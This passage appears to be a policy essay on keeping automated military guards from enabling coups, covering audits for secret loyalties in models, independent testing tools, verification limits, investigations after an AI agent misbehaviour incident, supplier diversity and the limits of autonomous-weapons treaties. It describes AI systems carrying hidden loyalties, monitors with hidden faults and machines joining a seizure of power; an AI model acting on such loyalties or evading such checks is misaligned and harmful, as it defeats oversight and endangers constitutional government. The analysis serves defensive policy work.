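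Auditors could look for hidden loyalties before an army deployed its machines. The Forethought report says that they should examine the models, the training data and the training code, and that developers should protect all of these even from their own senior executives. Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the computers used to build AI, auditing data, auditing models and monitoring systems in use, but they judge all four layers of defence to be seriously underdeveloped. Monitors can also have hidden faults, so the research agenda on secret loyalties advises governments to obtain their testing tools from sources independent of the systems they test.

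Inspectors have no instrument comparable to those used in arms control for checking whose orders an automated guard would follow. A 1987 nuclear treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. In their position paper on arms control, Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody can measure an AI system's future behaviour in a way that experts on both sides would accept. They suggest that researchers work on developing such measurements and that governments meanwhile try smaller steps, such as telling each other more about their military AI.

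Investigating failures afterwards could also help. Since the Hugging Face incident, METR has called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, to examine how it happened and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The findings would be useful for the next version of a guard but would come too late to help during a coup.

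Forethought's report makes another proposal, that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that nobody be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Rulers have divided their forces for centuries to protect themselves from officers, a practice called counterbalancing, but this proposal is also meant to protect a constitution from the ruler.

Several suppliers are useful only if their systems are really different. Pilster and Böhmelt's formula for the effective number of armed forces shows how much can depend on this. If three suppliers provide 50, 30 and 20 percent of a country's military machines, the effective number is

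1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.6.

If the two largest suppliers build on the same underlying AI model, a fault or secret loyalty in that model would affect 80 percent of the machines. The effective number would then be

1 ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.5.

The machines also need instructions to resist any among them that try to seize power. Davidson warns that without such instructions, a small disloyal part of the force could be enough for a coup, because the other machines would not resist out of fear of a new ruler, as rival human forces do. But these instructions could also lead two forces that are both meant to be loyal to the constitution to start fighting over a misunderstanding.

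Since 2014 governments have discussed a related problem, human control of autonomous weapons, in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few countries can block a ban. The UN secretary-general has called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that operate without human control or oversight.

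A treaty under the convention would do little to control an automated palace guard. The convention covers wars between states and, for countries that have accepted an amendment, civil wars. It excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence", so it would not apply to machines that cleared protesters from a square, and might not apply to machines that fought off a coup in a single afternoon. The UN General Assembly, which held consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, is not bound by these limits and could deal with policing. Until governments agree on something broader, human rights law and national laws apply at home, and a ruler who wants an automated guard can often change the national laws.

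Requiring a person to approve every attack would not by itself stop a ruler from misusing an automated guard, because he or one obedient officer could approve them all. To restrain him as soldiers can, the law would have to require approval from several people whom he could not easily replace. Those people could refuse an unlawful order, but they could also disable the guard during a coup against a lawful government.
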